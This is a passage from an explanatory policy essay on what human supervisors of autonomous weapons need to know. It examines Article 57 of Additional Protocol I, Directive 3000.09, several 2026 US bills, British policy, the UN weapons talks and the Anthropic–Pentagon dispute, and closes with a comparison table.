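An enemy could respond by sending slow drones. If the officers lower the minimum speed to include them, helicopters match the profile again and the supervisor has to tell the two apart. The supervisor would at least have more time to do this, since a drone at 50 metres a second takes 100 seconds to cover the last five kilometres, while a missile at 300 metres a second takes about 17.

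### A town with civilians

Suppose a commander wants a drone to destroy rocket launchers hidden in a town. Planners can mark hospitals and schools as forbidden areas, choose a small warhead and test the drone over similar streets. They still can't know who will be walking past a launcher when the drone finds it.

Suppose the planners estimate a one-in-ten chance that someone will be within range of the blast at any given moment. If the drone attacks 15 launchers, there is about a 79% chance that someone will be within range during at least one attack. The planners can foresee this, but they don't know which attacks will hurt someone, so they have to accept or reject all 15 together. A person with a live picture could delay the one or two that would hurt someone and let the rest go ahead.

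They could restrict the drone further, for instance to launchers that have just fired, during a curfew, in two streets a patrol has checked. Each limit makes the town a little more like the open sea, but leaves fewer launchers the drone may attack. Even if the drone would kill fewer people than shelling the town would, that isn't a reason to leave it unwatched when a working link and a trained supervisor are available.

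Planning does reduce what that supervisor has to work out. The planners can tell them where the hospital is, how the drone tends to fail and how much doubt should trigger a veto. The supervisor still has to work out what the people near the launcher are doing.

The planners can also have someone else keep checking their assumptions, such as that the curfew is in force and that it isn't snowing. One person could check ten such assumptions every few minutes for dozens of drones, but couldn't judge all those drones' targets. If the curfew ended early, a single order could recall every drone that still had a radio link.

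## What do laws and military rules require a supervisor to know?

Current rules focus more on a supervisor's training and controls than on what the supervisor can see. An armed force can often comply by teaching operators how a weapon works and giving them a way to switch it off, even if the operators have no evidence of their own about a particular target.

### The duty to call off an attack

The rule closest to a veto is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war. Under Article 57, an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or that civilian harm would be excessive.

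On this reading, the supervisor's duty to act shrinks as the display gets worse. A supervisor who sees a school bus drive onto the bridge may have to act. But if the screen shows only a box labelled "launcher", the bus may not become apparent, and the supervisor may break no rule by letting the attack go ahead.

Article 57 limits this problem by requiring those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. If a second camera is available and there is time to use it, failing to look could itself be a breach. But what is feasible depends on the circumstances, and a commander under fire can argue that another unit needed the camera more. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

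### What Directive 3000.09 asks of operators

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has more to say about the person at the console. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version adds several more specific demands:

- Training must help operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions.
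- Trained operators must find the interface easy to understand. It must show them the system's status and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.
- Testers must check the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.

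The US Army's training for its Patriot operators in 2003 left out a known fault in the weapon. Under the training requirement, an army that did the same now would have trouble claiming that its operators understood the weapon's limitations.

The interface requirement is weaker. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile that was easy to understand but wrong. A drone's display could likewise show that the drone is in automatic mode, that every sensor is working and that the target is a launcher. The supervisor would still have no independent evidence of whether the lorry is a launcher.

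The directive's definition of a supervised weapon implies that operators need some time to step in, but the directive sets no minimum time and no limit on how many weapons one person may watch.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition. Some flexibility is reasonable, because the supervisor of a ship's gun on the open sea needs to know much less than the supervisor of a drone over a town. But a flexible rule can still set a minimum, and without one an armed force could decide that whatever its current staff and screens allow is appropriate.

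The directive also has few rules for software that only recommends targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that supports decisions about force, including target development and recommendations to attack. These guidelines could cover a system like Maven, which mostly falls outside the directive's rules for autonomous weapons.

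Because the directive is internal policy, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. The June 2026 memorandum set a 90-day deadline for an update, which passed by the end of September. It is unclear whether the update keeps the requirements for training and interfaces.

### What the Senate committee would add

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn much of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association, autonomous weapons would have to:

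- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets

The monitoring requirement comes closest to addressing what a supervisor can see. Depending on how the Pentagon interpreted it, "adequate" could mean a live picture and a note of which friendly aircraft are nearby, or a battery gauge and a map.

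Records of targeting logic would mainly help people who investigate an attack. They could also improve training, for example if investigators found that a drone kept mistaking farm trailers for launchers and someone told its supervisors. The draft would create a collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Like reports of the Patriot's early close calls, these would help only if the people who plan training acted on them.

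The draft makes the Pentagon's testing office responsible for checking these weapons. The same year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so thorough checks seem less likely.

Most of the committee's text follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill defines levels of human judgment by how much risk a weapon's failure would pose to human life or safety. Level 1 covers little or no risk, and Level 2 covers moderate to high risk. The bill doesn't specify what a person must know or do differently at Level 2.

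Other parts of the Coons–Reed bill are more useful. Operators would have to "retain the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences or behaviors", which requires knowledge as well as controls. Personnel would also have to "consistently monitor" AI-enabled autonomous weapons in use. Research on long passive watches suggests that people can't stay alert just because they are ordered to, so a limit on shift length would do more than this requirement.

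The bill would require a senior official to verify, before the Pentagon fields a weapon, that its interface and training "have been demonstrated" to let people exercise appropriate judgment. The official could ask for results from a test that included planted wrongful targets. The results would show what share of attacks on those targets the supervisors stopped in time, and how many proper attacks they stopped by mistake. But the bill doesn't require those figures, and an official could accept a demonstration in which operators merely pressed the right buttons.

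A verification would last three years and cover substantially similar versions of the weapon. As explained earlier, new software can invalidate old test results. The bill partly deals with this by requiring tests after changes to check that critical safety features haven't got worse. But a drone could pass those tests and still start to fail in ways its supervisors had never seen in training.

### The exceptions

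The Coons–Reed bill exempts several kinds of weapon from its requirements. One exemption covers supervised weapons that intercept sudden or mass attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. Ship guns and Patriot missile systems would often qualify.

Treating these weapons differently is reasonable, since a slow approval process could leave a ship without its defence. But the bill's training and interface rules apply only to weapons covered by its general policy, so the exemption seems to remove those rules too. The Patriot shootdowns show why that is a mistake. Those crews had little time for each decision, so they had more need to know beforehand how the system tended to fail. Directive 3000.09 handles this better by exempting similar defensive weapons from senior-level review while still calling for their operators to be trained.

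Another exemption would allow a weapon that nobody watches continuously. The Secretary of Defense would first have to find the weapon "safer and more reliable" for its intended use than approved alternatives with continuous human supervision. The Secretary would then notify the defence committees in Congress, and any of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

This makes the argument for unsupervised weapons testable. It would also expose a disagreement about what to count. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed attacks, supervision raised the total number of mistakes but cut wrongful attacks from 50 to 20. The unsupervised weapon is therefore more reliable if every mistake counts equally, but it is more dangerous to civilians. The bill requires findings on both reliability and civilian safety, so an unsupervised weapon with these results should fail.

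A memo on the bill, quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), described human oversight and manual override as requirements "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". A threshold makes sense if the supervisor's only purpose is to catch errors. People who think a human should take moral responsibility for each killing would want the supervisor to stay even after the machine had passed the threshold.

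### Rival bills that ask for more

Three other bills come closer to saying what a person must know.

The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, from Democratic senator Mark Kelly, would require giving operators enough information about a weapon's status and decision logic to understand and oversee it. The Senate committee adopted substantial parts of the bill. A learned classifier's "decision logic" is hard to present in a readable form, and a supervisor would gain more from a plain list of the objects the classifier tends to confuse.

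Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would require something like that list. Before a high-consequence system entered service, the Pentagon would have to document its known limitations, failure modes and assumptions. It would also need clear procedures for trained operators to override or end the system's functions, along with "the circumstances requiring such actions". Of these American texts, only this bill comes close to specifying when supervisors should overrule the machine. The circumstances might be limited to simple malfunctions, but they could also include snow, recurring errors or a report from an observer near the road.

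The third bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The requirement would last for five years after the law takes effect, and missile defence would be exempt. A Republican and two Democrats in the House proposed the bill.

That would help with errors like the chatbot's about the Chinese ship. It might not have helped at Minab, because the official target database that mislabelled the school is a non-AI source. A commander could have complied with the law by checking an AI suggestion against the database and finding that they agreed. The rule would work better if it required a recent source that doesn't rely on the same evidence as the AI suggestion.

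The House bill would also require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. Because any one of these would be enough, a supervisor with a veto could satisfy the requirement, no matter how little that supervisor could see.

### The December 2026 defence bill

House and Senate negotiators released an agreed defence bill on 8 December 2026. It draws on the Senate committee's version and the one the House passed in July, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026).

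It is not yet confirmed whether the Senate's rules on supervision survived. The Senate's version, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), had put them in its sections on AI. Section 1647 covered policy on autonomous weapons, and section 1653 covered human oversight of the use of force. A nearby section called for an assessment of how AI affects soldiers' ability to keep their skills. Skill loss is one of the main worries about long-term supervision.

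The procurement and research titles of the agreed bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, cover some autonomous equipment. For example, one section sets "operational autonomy requirements" for unmanned surface vessels. No section heading in those two titles mentions a general rule on human supervision, but this is weak evidence that the negotiators dropped the Senate's rules, since the Senate hadn't put them in those titles either. For now it is safer to treat the Senate's rules as proposals. Even an agreed text becomes law only after both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

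### Britain's policy

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper from the UK Ministry of Defence, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand, so a British commander might comply without a supervisor.

The paper sets stricter requirements for understanding. Personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the AI systems they work with, and designers must explicitly provide for that understanding in the system. Depending on the job, people may need to know what the system is for, where it should not be used, how well it performs and how it can fail.

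This describes the first thing a supervisor needs better than "appropriate levels of human judgment" does. It also ties the required knowledge to the role, so the ministry could ask more of a drone's supervisor than of a clerk. But much still depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted, and the policy deals with knowledge of the system far more than with evidence about a target. A supervisor could know exactly how a drone fails in snow and still have no way to tell whether this lorry belongs to a plumber.

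### What the UN talks have agreed

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the treaty's expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its use, and give operators appropriate training and instructions.

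The group's later draft text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Most of the measures that define this phrase are the kind of limits a commander sets before launch. They reduce what a supervisor has to work out, but they don't specify what the supervisor must still be able to see. The draft therefore suits a ship's gun on the open sea better than a drone in a town.

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist reports that states gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. The states will decide whether it should be binding only after the group has drafted it. The convention works by consensus, so a few of its 128 member states can block an agreement that the rest want.

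The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate prohibitions. It has long argued that the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and that autonomy can reduce civilian deaths by making attacks more precise. The second argument is serious, since a treaty that banned a more accurate weapon could lead to more deaths. But a rule on what supervisors must know would still allow a precise weapon with a well-informed supervisor, so the argument doesn't count against such a rule.

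Russia also says that existing law is enough. It raised procedural objections at the conference and pointed to an earlier paper in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Russia's conduct makes its case harder to accept. If the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia attack is right, Russian forces sent drones into a city with no way to call them back.

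On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. They and most other participating governments hold that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. For example, Article 57 imposes a duty that begins when something "becomes apparent", which assumes that somebody is there to notice it. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

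The Red Cross wants binding rules too, and said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Since 2021, it has held that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, places and duration, along with effective human supervision and timely intervention. Its main reason is that users don't know exactly what such a weapon will strike.

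This proposal goes further than the other international ones, because it would make a weapon unlawful if its users didn't understand it well enough. States could still disagree about how much understanding is enough, for example if a weapon had been tested on dry farmland but not in snow.

Swiss officials, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". It at least gives the expert group a deadline. But if states agree on a text by leaving "context-appropriate" undefined, the result could be a binding treaty that requires no more of a supervisor than Directive 3000.09 does.

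### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position on weapons by saying that today's leading models were not reliable enough to power weapons that take people out of the loop entirely. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability.

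The Pentagon's reply was mainly about who sets the terms for its operational decisions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department would not let any company dictate those terms, though he also said it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement.

Both sides could therefore be right about their main points. A model may be too unreliable to choose targets, and it may still be the government's job to decide whether it is. The Pentagon can argue that voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and that a commander can't stop during a battle to consult a contract. Anthropic can reply that no company has to sell its product for a use it thinks unsafe, and that the maker may know most about how the product fails.

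Supervisors need to know a weapon's limits, and much of that knowledge comes from the people who built and tested it. A contract could require a supplier to disclose known failures to the people who train supervisors, regardless of who has the final say over how the military uses the model.

After the talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March while the case went on, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation before a final ruling.

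By June the dispute had also reached Congress. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) presented the Coons–Reed bill as following attempts to "blacklist" AI companies for insisting on safeguards. The committee's draft would ban lethal force by AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Setting the limit by law instead of in a company's contract would answer the Pentagon's objection about authority. It would do less to address Anthropic's worry, since the law would use the same undefined phrase as the directive.

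Neither Anthropic's public position nor the Pentagon's covers supervised weapons in much detail. Anthropic objected to weapons with no person in the loop at all, and the Pentagon said it wanted human involvement. Both positions might allow a drone that attacks by itself while its tired operator is also watching thirty other drones.

### How the texts compare

The table rates each text against the five working conditions set out earlier. "Required" means the text makes the condition mandatory in some form. "Implied" means an armed force would find it hard to comply in good faith without meeting the condition, and "absent" means it could ignore the condition and still comply. The ratings cover only the texts' requirements, and an armed force may do better or worse in practice.

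| Text | Status | Weapon's limits | Evidence about the case | Competence to judge it | Time and attention | When to overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Treaty in force | Implied | Implied | Implied | Absent | Absent |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Pentagon policy, update ordered | Required | Implied | Implied | Implied | Absent |
| Senate committee's draft | Proposal, survival unconfirmed | Required | Implied | Implied | Implied | Absent |
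| Gillibrand bill | Proposal | Required | Absent | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| House bill on AI-generated targets | Proposal | Absent | Required of commanders, for five years | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| British policy (2022) | Ministry policy | Required | Implied | Implied | Absent | Implied |
| UN expert group's draft | Under discussion until 2028 | Implied | Implied | Implied | Absent | Absent |
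| Red Cross position | Proposal | Required | Implied | Implied | Required | Absent |
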